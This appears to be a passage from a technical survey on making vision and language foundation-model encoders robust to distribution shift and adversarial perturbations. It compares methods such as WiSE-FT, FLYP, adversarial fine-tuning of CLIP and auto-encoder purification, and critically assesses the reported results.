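SynBench, which Ko, Chen and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests the encoder on synthetic data. It draws inputs for two classes from normal distributions, for which the best possible trade-off between accuracy and robustness is known. If the distributions have centres at ±μ and spread σ, as in the Gaussian model from Miller and colleagues, the best accuracy is Φ(‖μ‖/σ). An attacker who can move an input a distance ε reduces this to Φ((‖μ‖ − ε)/σ). For example, with ‖μ‖ = 2σ and ε = σ, accuracy falls from 97.7% to 84.1%.

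SynBench passes the synthetic inputs through the encoder, measures the same trade-off in the representation, and compares it with the trade-off in the inputs. To score well, an encoder must be stable and also keep the classes apart. However, normally distributed pixels look like noise, so good behaviour on them doesn't guarantee good behaviour on photographs or tissue slides.

### Can the weights alone reveal robustness?

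In *Pretraining Shapes Spectral Structure*, Bae, Yoo and colleagues (2026) look for signs of robustness in the weights, which requires no images. A weight matrix stretches its input by different factors in different directions. These factors, called singular values, form the matrix's spectrum. A spectrum can be summarised by its stable rank, the sum of the squared factors divided by the largest squared factor. Four equal factors give a stable rank of 4, while factors of 4, 1, 1 and 1 give 19/16, or about 1.2.

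In their theory, a model loses more accuracy under a shift when the spectrum of its representation spreads into many weak directions, because the shift then has more directions in which to disturb the prediction. The proof depends on six assumptions, including that the shift resembles random noise added to the representation. The weights give only an indirect estimate of this spread, and the relation between the estimate and the spread can reverse from one type of model to another.

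Bae and colleagues therefore sorted 116 models into 15 groups by architecture, pre-training method and sometimes type of data. The models cover seven modalities, including text, images, audio and proteins. They fitted a linear probe to each model and measured how much accuracy it lost under one shift. Then they chose a statistic separately for each group, and whether higher or lower values of it should predict greater robustness.

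The selected statistics correctly ordered 92% of the model pairs within groups, and their average absolute rank correlation with the accuracy loss was 0.82. The best single statistic for all 116 models together reached only 0.245. The next table compares the selected statistic with the number of parameters in seven of the groups.

| Group | Models | Correlation, selected statistic | Correlation, number of parameters |
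|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Pythia and GPT-Neo (text) | 16 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| ESM, AnKH and AMPLIFY (proteins) | 11 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT (text) | 10 | 0.81 | 0.30 |
| Supervised vision transformers | 7 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Supervised convolutional networks | 7 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| CLIP and SigLIP | 6 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Mamba (text) | 5 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The results look stronger than they are because Bae and colleagues chose the statistics using the same accuracy losses that the statistics were then used to predict. Eleven of the 15 groups contain eight models or fewer, so high correlations can arise by chance. Five models, for example, can be ranked in 120 ways, and 16 of these rankings have a rank correlation of at least 0.8 with the true order or its reverse. A random statistic therefore does this well 13% of the time. Choosing among ten unrelated statistics, and using each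 in either direction, gives a 76% chance of finding at least one that does this well. Real statistics overlap, so the chance is lower in practice but still far from negligible.

The reported figures are medians of correlations, each computed with one model left out. This reduces the influence of any single model, but it doesn't correct for the choice of statistic, which was based on all the models. Bae and colleagues acknowledge that their significance tests don't correct for this choice either. The same problem affects their comparison of coarse and fine groupings, because smaller groups and more choices would raise the average correlation even if the statistics were random numbers.

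Larger groups are more convincing in principle. A correlation of 0.71 among 16 models would rarely arise by chance, even with ten statistics to choose from. But in three groups, including the protein group and the BERT group in the table, the researchers removed models that didn't fit the pattern. One was DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, which lost less accuracy than its statistic predicted.

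The number of parameters, a simpler predictor, matched or beat the selected statistic in six groups. Bae and colleagues discount two of these cases because larger models were more robust, and they had expected the opposite. But they used the data to help choose the expected direction for each spectral statistic, so it seems fair to do the same for the number of parameters.

The conclusions are limited further because the tests used only strong Gaussian noise on all five groups of vision models, and robustness to noise is a poor predictor of robustness on new photographs. The tests also measured the raw drop in accuracy, which partly reflects a model's standard accuracy.

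The best evidence would come from models that played no part in the selection. Bae and colleagues recorded predictions for three more families before testing them, and the predicted direction was right each time. Two of these tests compared only two models, so a random guess would have had a 50% chance of being right in each. The larger of the two protein models was more robust, as predicted, but it lost 13 points of accuracy rather than the roughly 53 expected from calibration on other protein models.

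The third family consisted of 11 models for brain recordings, with a correlation of 0.82. This result is more persuasive, but the statistic was not among those selected for the original 15 groups, and the 11 models exclude a related one that contradicted the prediction. The study gives reasons to look for robustness in the weights, but a developer can't yet use it to choose confidently between two encoders.

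### The same attention, different robustness

A direct way to test whether an internal property makes a model robust is to copy it into another model. Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, did this with attention maps. A vision transformer divides a picture into patches, and its attention maps record how strongly each patch draws on every other patch. People often inspect these maps to see which parts of a picture a model uses, and some researchers have treated clear maps as evidence of robustness.

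Ponnock pre-trained a small vision transformer, the teacher, on unlabelled pictures from 100 ImageNet classes. One group of student models started with the teacher's weights and was fine-tuned as usual. Another group started with random weights and was trained both to classify the pictures and to reproduce the teacher's attention maps. This second group copied the maps almost exactly. Its average divergence from the teacher's maps was 0.017, compared with 1.65 for the fine-tuned students, even though they had started with the teacher's weights.

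The students with copied attention were still less robust when a rule based on standard accuracy determined when training stopped. Ponnock measured robustness as accuracy under shift divided by standard accuracy, averaged over ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNetV2. The table shows three training runs with different random seeds, and each cell gives standard accuracy followed by this ratio.

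| Run | Copied attention, stopped early | Copied attention, all 300 passes | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (stopped after 145 passes) | 82.5% / 0.437 | 88.5% / 0.490 | 89.2% / 0.494 |
| 2 (stopped after 220 passes) | 86.1% / 0.459 | 87.9% / 0.490 | 89.0% / 0.491 |
| 3 (stopped after 290 passes) | 88.0% / 0.478 | 88.3% / 0.485 | 89.3% / 0.496 |

Most of the gap closed when the students with copied attention completed their training. In the first run, it shrank from 0.058 to 0.004. Meanwhile, the attention maps barely changed. In the run that Ponnock followed most closely, one measure of the maps' structure stayed almost constant after the first 24 passes through the data. A score based on that structure would have been nearly the same at pass 24 and pass 300, while accuracy under shift was still improving.

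The choice of measure explains part of this improvement, because the ratio tends to rise with standard accuracy even when ρ is zero. When Ponnock used the distance from a fitted baseline instead, robustness fell with longer training. The comparison of completed and fine-tuned students is less affected, because their standard accuracies are close.

After full training, fine-tuned students still led by 2.5 to 3.8 points on ImageNet-A in every run. The one fine-tuned student that Ponnock tested on synthetic corruptions was about 4.5 points ahead of the students with copied attention.

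In another experiment, Ponnock added a training penalty that made different patches attend to more varied parts of the picture, which he had predicted would narrow the gap. The attention maps changed by half the difference between the two groups of students, but robustness did not clearly change. With three runs at each penalty strength, the experiment could have missed an effect of a few points. Together, the results suggest that the remaining difference lies in the features the students learned rather than in where they attend, although Ponnock did not measure the features directly.

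### Why stability alone is not enough

An encoder that gives every input the same representation has an AS score and a DivergenceRadius of zero, the best possible values. But it is useless, because no head can distinguish between any two inputs. Liu and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem when they trained an encoder only to keep its representation stable under edits. The encoder became more stable but worse at classifying unedited pictures.

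A developer can rule out the constant encoder by also checking accuracy on a few tasks, or by using a measure such as SynBench that rewards separation between classes. A harder problem is that which changes should matter depends on the task. Suppose a hospital wants one head to recognise tumours and another to reject out-of-focus slides. The first head should ignore the blur that the second has to detect.

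Suppose also that the representation has two coordinates, one for the shape of the cells and one for sharpness, and that blurring a slide moves it by (0, −2). If the difference between the tumour head's two rows is (2, 0), blur doesn't change its margin. If the difference for the focus head is (0, 2), the margin changes by 4, and that head can't reject the slide without this change. The movement has length 2 and the weight difference has norm 2 in both cases, so the guarantee is the same for both heads. An encoder without the second coordinate would have a better stability score but couldn't support the focus head.

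Even within a single task, the ranking of encoders may depend on where the data come from. In the audit of blood-cell encoders, the frozen encoders ranked differently on different laboratories' images, although the cell types to recognise were the same.

In a 2025 comment on biomedical foundation models, Xian and colleagues argue that tests should be based on a specification of the task and should prioritise the failures that matter most. For the tumour classifier, the specification might list the scanners and stains in use, how much blur staff will accept, and the acceptable error rate for each patient group. Measures such as the AS score can still help decide which tests to run first. If the score on unlabelled slides from one scanner is ten times as high as on the others, the hospital has good reason to label slides from that scanner first.

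## Should robustness be added in pre-training or in fine-tuning?

A developer who finds that an encoder is fragile has to decide whether to fix it in pre-training or in fine-tuning. The company that trains the encoder could change the pre-training, which might help every user. A user could instead change the fine-tuning and focus on the shifts that matter for one task. The choice depends on which shifts a method covers, what it costs and who pays, whether the gain survives later training, and how much the method lowers standard accuracy.

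### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training replaces the loss on each example with the highest loss that an allowed change to the input could cause:

minimise over θ: E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Here E is the average over training examples (x, y), ℓ is the loss, and ε is the largest change the attacker may make. Each training step first attacks the current model, for example with PGD, then trains it on x + δ instead of x. The developer must choose ε and the type of change in advance. Training against tiny pixel changes gives the model no examples of a new camera or a different stain.

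Adversarial training with ten steps of PGD needs ten extra forward and backward passes through the network, so each update takes roughly 11 times as much computing as usual. *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness* (Liu, Huang et al., 2025) cites a small image network that took one hour to train on CIFAR-10 normally and more than 20 hours with adversarial training. It also cites an estimate of up to $4.6 million for pre-training the language model GPT-3 without any attacks. Ten times that cost would be up to $46 million.

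Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) tested adversarial pre-training on a much smaller scale, before anyone used the term "foundation model", in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*. They trained a network on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels and altered by adversarial attacks, then adapted it to CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 with five more passes of adversarial training. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. Each table cell gives standard accuracy, then accuracy under attack.

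| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.0 / 0.0 | 81.0 / 0.0 |
| Adversarial, from scratch | 87.3 / 45.8 | 59.1 / 24.3 |
| Adversarial pre-training, then adversarial fine-tuning | 87.1 / 57.4 | 59.2 / 33.5 |

Compared with adversarial training from scratch, adversarial pre-training raised accuracy under attack by 11.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 9.2 on CIFAR-100. It barely changed accuracy on unaltered images, so measuring only that would have missed the benefit. But with or without the pre-training, the adversarially trained networks were less accurate on unaltered images than the ordinary one, by about 9 points on CIFAR-10 and 22 on CIFAR-100.

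The gain didn't depend on pre-training with the same kinds of object. In smaller networks, removing 153 ImageNet classes related to CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy under attack by only about one percentage point. The type of attack mattered more, since pre-training without attacks, or with attacks aimed at one particular wrong class, gave no substantial robustness.

### Does the robustness survive adaptation?

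Hendrycks and colleagues used adversarial training for both pre-training and adaptation. They also tried retraining only the last layer on attacked images, which gave 46.6% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. This was slightly more than adversarial training from scratch, so the encoder had carried over a good deal of robustness. But most users would adapt the encoder with ordinary training, so the experiment doesn't answer this question for them.

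If they train only a new head, much of the robustness can survive. Liu, Huang and colleagues describe a common procedure in which researchers adversarially train an encoder with a contrastive loss, then fit a new last layer on unaltered images. The resulting classifier resists attacks much better than one trained from scratch on the task. Among the work that observed this inheritance, they cite a 2021 paper by Fan and colleagues, *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?*

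Ordinary full fine-tuning, however, can remove nearly all of the resistance to attacks, as it did with the CIFAR-100 encoder in the previous section. A user can therefore undo most of the benefit of a provider's adversarial pre-training without noticing, since the user's standard accuracy may well go up.

### Pre-training for the worst-served task

Pre-training can also aim at a different kind of worst case. An encoder that works well on average may serve some tasks badly, just as a classifier with good average accuracy may fail on a small group of patients. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Robust Pre-Training for Worst-Case Downstream Adaptation*, divide pre-training into several tasks and minimise the loss on the worst one:

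minimise over θ: max over t of E [ ℓ_t(θ, z) ],

where z is a training example and ℓ_t is the loss on task t. Ordinary pre-training minimises the average of these losses instead.

Training only on the currently worst task would make the updates jump from one task to another. The method therefore trains on all the tasks, with weights proportional to exp(αℓ_t), where ℓ_t is the loss on task t. With α = 1, which the researchers used in most experiments, three tasks with losses of 1, 2 and 3 get weights of about 9%, 24% and 67%. Each update takes about as much computation as an ordinary one, so the method needs far less computation than adversarial training.

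For a language model based on BERT, each of the nine tasks was to fill in missing words of one type, such as verbs, nouns or adjectives. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on eight standard language tasks and compared it with a model that used the same nine groups but gave no extra weight to the harder ones. The largest gain was on CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical. The CoLA score was the lowest of the eight without the extra weight, and rose from 54.4 to 61.4 with it. Six other scores rose by 0.1 to 4.3 points, and one fell by half a point.

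These gains survived ordinary fine-tuning, which adversarial robustness often doesn't. But they are gains across tasks, each tested on data from its usual source, so they don't show that the model loses less accuracy when the data change. Wang and colleagues note that differences in the data can be written into the losses ℓ_t. The same objective could therefore target distribution shifts if the groups were hospitals or cameras instead of parts of speech, though it would still cover only the sources someone had thought to include.

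### Averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning

For natural shifts, pre-training on varied data already gives CLIP a lot of robustness, so the problem for a user is to keep it. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, proposed a very simple method called WiSE-FT. The user fine-tunes the model as usual, then averages each weight with its value before fine-tuning:

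θ = (1 − α) θ_zero-shot + α θ_fine-tuned.

The average is the zero-shot model when α = 0 and the fine-tuned model when α = 1. It is a single network of the same size, so it takes no extra computing to train or run. The table gives results for a large CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet.

| Test | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Average of the two (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% | 86.2% | 86.8% |
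| ImageNetV2 | 70.5% | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0% | 79.8% | 89.4% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9% | 57.9% | 64.7% |
| ObjectNet | 69.1% | 63.3% | 71.1% |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7% | 65.4% | 79.9% |
| Mean of the five shifts | 73.4% | 68.6% | 76.9% |

The averaged model beat both of the others on every test. Fine-tuning had lowered accuracy under distribution shift by almost 5 points, and averaging recovered all of that and added another 3.5 points, without lowering standard accuracy.

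The reason is easiest to see when fine-tuning changes only the head. The scores are then W φ(x), so averaging the two heads gives the same result as averaging their scores, and the more confident model tends to determine the prediction. Suppose the correct class for a sketch leads by 3 in the zero-shot scores but trails by 1 in the fine-tuned scores. It then leads by 1 in the average. For a photograph, the correct class might lead by 4 in the fine-tuned scores and trail by 1 in the zero-shot scores, so it leads by 1.5 in the average.

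This only helps if each model is more confident on the inputs it handles better. Wortsman and colleagues found that this was mostly true. The zero-shot classifier had the larger margin between its top two scores on shifted images, and the fine-tuned one had the larger margin on ImageNet.

With full fine-tuning, the averaged network's scores are no longer a simple average of the two networks' scores. Averaging two networks trained from different random weights usually gives a network that does no better than chance. Here the fine-tuned network started from the pre-trained network's weights, and accuracy stayed high all along the line between them. It is still not known why the averaged network can be better than both.

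### How to choose α

Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when the user knows nothing about the shift. Using the shifted test data to choose the best single value raised mean accuracy under shift only from 76.9% to 77.4%. For a different model, pre-trained on Google's JFT images, they report that α = 0.8 raised accuracy under shift by 2.2 points and kept ImageNet accuracy within 0.2 points of the fine-tuned model's.

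Choosing α by standard accuracy can go wrong when the zero-shot model is poor at the task. With α = 0.5, Wortsman and colleagues improved on the fine-tuned model under shift by 3.5 points on FMoW (satellite images) and 6.2 points on iWildCam (camera-trap photographs). Goyal, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Finetune like you pretrain*, chose the α with the highest standard validation accuracy and got no benefit for ordinary fine-tuning on either dataset. Their zero-shot model scored only 8.7 on iWildCam's standard test, so giving it any weight probably lowered validation accuracy. They also used a smaller encoder, which may explain part of the difference.

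Averaging also protects against a bad choice of training settings. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned one CLIP model with two different learning rates. ImageNet accuracy differed by only 0.3 points, but accuracy under shift differed by as much as 8 points, a gap that a developer can't detect on the standard test. After averaging, the higher learning rate no longer forced a trade-off between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift.

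The method as described needs a model with a zero-shot head, which encoders trained only on images lack. For such encoders, Singh and colleagues averaged a linear-probe model with its fine-tuned version. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies the idea to language models that solve mathematics problems. It averages an early and a late version from the same fine-tuning run to combine the early version's more varied answers with the late version's higher accuracy on the first try.

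### Fine-tuning with the pre-training loss

Averaging recovers robustness after fine-tuning has reduced it. Goyal and colleagues tried to preserve more robustness during fine-tuning by continuing to train CLIP the way it was pre-trained. Their method, FLYP, turns each label into a caption, such as "a photo of a lemon", and trains both encoders with the contrastive loss to match each image with its caption. The fine-tuned model then classifies images the same way zero-shot CLIP does.

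The table compares this with other ways of fine-tuning a medium-sized CLIP model. Each cell gives standard performance, then performance under shift. The scores are accuracy for ImageNet and FMoW, and macro-F1 for iWildCam. The FMoW score under shift is for the worst region.

| Method | ImageNet | ImageNet, with averaged weights | iWildCam | FMoW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3 / 58.7 | – | 8.7 / 11.0 | 20.4 / 18.7 |
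| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.4 / 54.8 | 82.5 / 61.3 | 48.1 / 35.0 | 68.5 / 39.2 |
| Head first, then fine-tuning | 81.8 / 60.5 | 82.1 / 61.8 | 49.7 / 34.7 | 68.4 / 40.4 |
| Pre-training loss | 82.6 / 60.2 | 82.9 / 63.2 | 52.2 / 35.6 | 68.6 / 41.3 |

On ImageNet, FLYP scored 5.4 points higher under shift than ordinary fine-tuning, but training the head first did equally well. FLYP did better than that approach when Goyal and colleagues also averaged the weights. On iWildCam, FLYP raised the standard score by 4 points but the score under shift by only 0.6, which is within the margin of error, so there it mostly improved performance on the task rather than robustness.

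Ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy under the ImageNet shifts by 4 points even though it started from CLIP's zero-shot head, so a random head can't be the only cause of the drop. The zero-shot head misclassifies nearly a third of ImageNet, so the encoder may change to correct larger errors than it would if fine-tuning started from a fitted linear probe.

Goyal and colleagues looked for the reason that FLYP works and ruled out several:

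- **Better use of the class names.** Training both encoders with the usual classification loss, and with the text vectors as the head, lowered the iWildCam scores by 2 points on the standard test and 0.6 under shift.
- **The contrastive loss alone.** Freezing the text encoder lowered them by 2.5 and 1.3 points.
- **Varied captions.** A single caption template worked as well as 80 on ImageNet.

Goyal and colleagues also tried to correct an obvious flaw in the loss. On a dataset of tumour slides with two classes, about half of the 256 images in a batch share a caption, but the loss treats each image as a wrong match for the other copies of its caption. Removing these false mismatches made the model 1.3 points worse. They conclude that matching the pre-training exactly is what matters, but they can't explain why. The method also needs a text encoder, so it doesn't help users of image-only encoders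 such as DINOv2.

### A teacher that remembers the start

Later work on natural shifts builds on both ideas. *TRACER* (Asadollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines contrastive fine-tuning with a "teacher", a second copy of the network whose outputs the model is also trained to imitate. The teacher's weights are an average of the model's weights from earlier in the same training run.

In earlier methods, the teacher is usually a running average of the model's weights in which the influence of old weights fades at a steady rate. If each step keeps 99.9% of the old average, weights from more than 5,000 steps ago contribute less than 1%. By the end of training, the teacher is almost identical to the model and no longer constrains it. TRACER's average emphasises the start and end of training. In its preferred version, the first tenth of training contributes about a fifth of the final average,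 so the teacher stays closer to the pre-trained model.

Asadollahzadeh and colleagues report that TRACER consistently improves calibration and accuracy under shift for three CLIP architectures. Their theory supports the method less than it may seem to. In their linear model, ordinary fine-tuning already leaves the encoder unchanged in directions that the task data don't cover, and it reaches the same solution as TRACER in the directions they do. The two methods would therefore produce the same encoder with enough training, so any real advantage has to come from stopping earlier or from effects that a linear model leaves out.

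### Making CLIP resist attacks

None of these methods trains on attacked images, and averaging two fragile networks doesn't produce a robust one. *The Geometry of Robustness* (Chopra, Halbe and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet with WiSE-FT and measured 0% accuracy under PGD attacks of up to 4/255.

Adversarial fine-tuning applies the worst-case objective to a pre-trained encoder. It aims to make the encoder robust for zero-shot use on many tasks, so a provider can also use it to add robustness after pre-training. TeCoA (Mao et al., 2022) trains the encoder to match attacked ImageNet images to the text vectors of their correct classes. FARE, introduced in *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann et al., 2024), needs no labels. It searches for the change that moves an image's vector furthest and trains the encoder to reduce that distance, which is close to minimising the AS score directly.

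*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which has nearly the same title as Goyal and colleagues' paper, argues that these methods depart too far from the way CLIP learned. Its method, AdvFLYP, trains on a million image-text pairs from the web instead of ImageNet. It attacks the images in each batch to raise CLIP's contrastive loss, then trains the image encoder to match the attacked images with their captions. A fuller version adds two penalties, which limit how far an attack moves the image's vector and how much it changes the pattern of matches with the captions.

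The earlier methods were re-run on the same CLIP encoder, and all the methods were tested on 14 datasets without training on any of them. Attacks could change each pixel value by up to 1/255. AutoAttack combines several attacks and is meant to be harder to withstand than PGD alone. PMG-AFT and TGA-ZSR extend TeCoA.

| Encoder | Unaltered images | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.0% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
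| FARE | 59.5% | 21.9% | 21.0% |
| TeCoA | 51.4% | 33.8% | 32.2% |
| PMG-AFT | 54.3% | 35.9% | 33.9% |
| TGA-ZSR | 53.3% | 37.9% | 0.1% |
| AdvFLYP | 54.3% | 36.0% | 34.9% |
| AdvFLYP with both penalties | 55.8% | 39.2% | 37.7% |

The basic version of AdvFLYP beat TeCoA by about 3 points both with and without attacks. With both penalties, it had the highest accuracy under attack but was 6 points less accurate than the original CLIP on unaltered images. FARE lost only 2.6 points on unaltered images but gained much less robustness. These attacks were also very weak. When Xing and colleagues allowed changes of up to 4/255, accuracy under AutoAttack fell to about 4%.

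TGA-ZSR seemed the best of the earlier methods when tested with PGD, but AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 0.1%. Its training had apparently made harmful changes to the input harder for PGD to find without removing them. Results from one kind of attack may therefore be very weak evidence of adversarial robustness.

The data and the loss both seem to contribute to AdvFLYP's results. When Xing and colleagues generated captions for ImageNet images and trained the encoder on the image-caption pairs with the contrastive loss, it beat the earlier methods but not AdvFLYP.

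### Resistance to attacks can cost robustness to natural shifts

Keeping CLIP's training recipe did little to protect its accuracy under natural shifts. On unaltered images, mean accuracy over ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet fell from 41.9% for the original CLIP to 33.3% for AdvFLYP with both penalties. On ImageNet-A alone, accuracy fell from 29.7% to 13.3%.

PMG-AFT did about as badly on these four sets, at 32.7%, although its ImageNet accuracy had risen from 59.8% to 61.7%. It was trained on ImageNet's images, so a user who tested only on ImageNet would have found the encoder both more accurate and far more resistant to attacks.

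Chopra and colleagues try to avoid this conflict with GRACE, a method that freezes the pre-trained weights and trains small additions to them, which keeps the model close to the original CLIP. During training, GRACE attacks these additions as well as the images, so that the model doesn't depend on exact weight values. Another loss term keeps an image's vector roughly the same under both kinds of attack.

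They checked how well the methods preserve the representation by comparing each class's average vector on ImageNet with its average vector on shifted or attacked images. A cosine similarity of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction.

| Method | Cosine under natural shift | Cosine under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| WiSE-FT | 0.91 | 0.57 |
| TeCoA | 0.78 | 0.72 |
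| GRACE | 0.89 | 0.85 |

WiSE-FT keeps class representations stable under natural shifts but not under adversarial attack. TeCoA does better than ordinary fine-tuning under attack but worse under natural shifts. GRACE does well on both. Chopra and colleagues report that GRACE has higher standard accuracy than zero-shot CLIP and nearly the same accuracy under shift (57.0% compared with 57.4%).

Its accuracy under attack was only 22.4%. That figure also comes from PGD, and the collapse of TGA-ZSR is a good reason to wait for results from stronger attacks before relying on it. Still, the result suggests that adversarial fine-tuning doesn't have to cause a large loss of accuracy under natural shift.

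### When the user can't change the encoder

Some users can't do any of this, because they lack the computing power or because the provider gives them access only to the encoder's outputs. Liu, Huang and colleagues propose cleaning the image before it reaches the encoder. They train an auto-encoder, a network that compresses an image into a short vector and then reconstructs the image from it. Its loss has two parts:

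reconstruction error + λ · (worst-case contrastive loss of the vector under attack).

The second part teaches the auto-encoder to produce nearly the same vector for an image and its attacked version, and different vectors for other images. The reconstruction should then leave out most of the attacker's change. Training needs unlabelled images from the task but no access to the foundation model. Afterwards, the user trains a linear head on the frozen encoder's output for the reconstructed images.

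The test used a large image encoder and attacks of 4/255 or 8/255, depending on the dataset. The attacker had full access to the auto-encoder, the encoder and the head. Each cell gives the result without the auto-encoder, then with it.

| Dataset | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under PGD (20 steps) | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.6% → 79.3% | 1.2% → 40.3% | 5.1% → 66.1% |
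| Ten ImageNet classes | 96.9% → 83.8% | 21.6% → 54.8% | 1.7% → 60.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.1% → 80.1% | 4.4% → 56.6% | 9.8% → 18.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 67.2% → 65.8% | 7.1% → 18.7% | – |

The gains are large, but it is hard to know how much of them is real. AutoAttack should succeed at least about as often as PGD, yet accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 66% under AutoAttack and 40% under PGD, so AutoAttack probably didn't work properly against this combination of networks. A real attacker can choose the more effective method, so accuracy would be at most 40% on CIFAR-10 and 18% on CIFAR-100.

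Liu and colleagues also prove a bound showing that the attack can't raise the classifier's loss by much if the contrastive loss is small. The bound includes a constant for how much the steps after the vector can magnify a small change in the vector. In this system, those steps include the reconstruction and the whole foundation model, so the constant may be very large.

A user who can change the encoder should do better. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, adversarial fine-tuning of the whole encoder gave 99.3% standard accuracy and 95.4% accuracy under PGD attack, compared with 96.7% and 80.3% for the auto-encoder with an ordinary head. But adversarial fine-tuning was up to ten times slower than ordinary fine-tuning. The auto-encoder also learns to reconstruct the task's own images, so it may reconstruct images from a new hospital or camera less well.

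### The case for each stage, and for using both

The case for adding robustness in pre-training is stronger for natural shifts. WiSE-FT can recover robustness that the zero-shot model had, but it doesn't expose the encoder to drawings or images from new cameras that were missing from the pre-training data. If the zero-shot model and the fine-tuned model both fail on a hospital's slides, averaging their weights is unlikely to help.

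For adversarial shifts, the argument for pre-training is that it can save compute. Suppose that ordinary pre-training takes as much compute as 1,000 ordinary fine-tuning runs, and that adversarial training takes ten times as much as ordinary training. Adversarial pre-training then adds the equivalent of 9,000 ordinary fine-tuning runs, while adversarial fine-tuning adds the equivalent of nine for each user. With more than 1,000 users, adversarial pre-training by the provider takes less compute overall.

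This calculation assumes that users keep the encoder frozen. If they use ordinary full fine-tuning, most of the robustness may disappear, and if they use adversarial fine-tuning, they still have to compute attacks themselves. They may need to compute fewer, since Hendrycks and colleagues used five passes over the data after adversarial pre-training, compared with 100 when training from scratch. Adversarial pre-training would also lower standard accuracy for everyone, including users whose images nobody has a reason to alter.

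Adding robustness in fine-tuning lets each user decide whether it is worth losing some accuracy. A hospital that worries only about new scanners can average the weights without extra computation and keep its standard accuracy. An insurer that pays claims based on customers' photographs has more reason to give up accuracy for resistance to attacks. Both also know their images better than the provider does, and can test the finished model on them.

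For natural shifts, adding robustness in both stages works best. In experiments by Goyal and colleagues, diverse pre-training followed by FLYP and weight averaging gave 82.9% accuracy on ImageNet and 63.2% under shift, compared with 81.4% and 54.8% for ordinary fine-tuning of the same encoder. Users still have to compare the fine-tuned models, because *ImageNet-RIB Benchmark* found that the most robust encoders before fine-tuning can be the least robust afterwards.

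For adversarial shifts, the best current compromise may be for providers to add a short stage of adversarial fine-tuning after ordinary pre-training, as in AdvFLYP. AdvFLYP used 1/400 as many image-text pairs as CLIP's pre-training set contains. Users would then fit only a head, because any ordinary training of the encoder after this stage could undo the robustness gained.

The table compares the methods on the four criteria. The standard accuracy figures come from different models and datasets, so they show only the rough size of each effect.

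| Method | Shifts covered | Cost, and who pays | Does the gain survive adaptation? | Effect on standard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse pre-training data | Natural shifts that resemble the data | Provider, for collecting and training on more data | With a frozen encoder and zero-shot head; fine-tuning often reduces it | Usually higher |
| Adversarial pre-training | Attacks within the chosen limit | Provider, about 10 times ordinary training | Partly with a new head; ordinary full fine-tuning can remove it | 9 points lower on CIFAR-10, 22 on CIFAR-100 |
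| Pre-training for the worst-served task | Differences between tasks, not shifts in the data | Provider, about the same as ordinary training | Yes, after ordinary fine-tuning | Higher on 7 of 8 language tasks |
| Weight averaging (WiSE-FT) | Natural shifts that the zero-shot model handles | User, nothing beyond ordinary fine-tuning | The user applies it after adaptation | 0.6 points higher on ImageNet |
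| Pre-training loss (FLYP) | Natural shifts, with uneven gains | User, who must also train the text encoder | It is part of the adaptation | 1.2 points higher on ImageNet |
| Adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP (AdvFLYP) | Very small attacks; natural shifts get worse | Provider or user, several times ordinary fine-tuning | Yes in zero-shot use; later full fine-tuning may remove it | 6 points lower over 14 datasets |
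| Auto-encoder before the encoder | Attacks, by an uncertain amount | User, for training a smaller extra network | The encoder doesn't change | 1 to 13 points lower |

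## Does the same gap appear in language models?

Language models also lose accuracy under distribution shift. The clearest measurements come from question-answering systems from 2020 to 2022, because researchers knew which task data the systems were trained on. With current models, it is often hard to tell whether a test set differs in distribution from the training data.

### What counts as a shift?

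Someone who fine-tunes a language model on questions about Wikipedia articles knows the task's training distribution, P. But companies train general-purpose models on vast amounts of text, often without disclosing which, so outsiders can't say how far a new test set is from the training data.

Researchers often have to assume that their test sets differ from a language model's training data. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) selects test sets that should differ, and states as an assumption that they do. In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) were unsure which of their test sets were unfamiliar to the large models they tested. They considered only one shift confirmed, in which the test data appeared after the model's developer had finished collecting training data.

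The training data may even contain the test questions, which is called contamination. Suppose a model has memorised a fraction c of a test set and can solve a fraction s of unfamiliar problems. Then

score = c + (1 − c)s.

A model that has memorised 30% of the test problems (c = 30%) and solves 50% of the rest (s = 50%) scores 65%. A model that has memorised none and solves 60% of unfamiliar problems scores only 60%, although it would do better on new ones.

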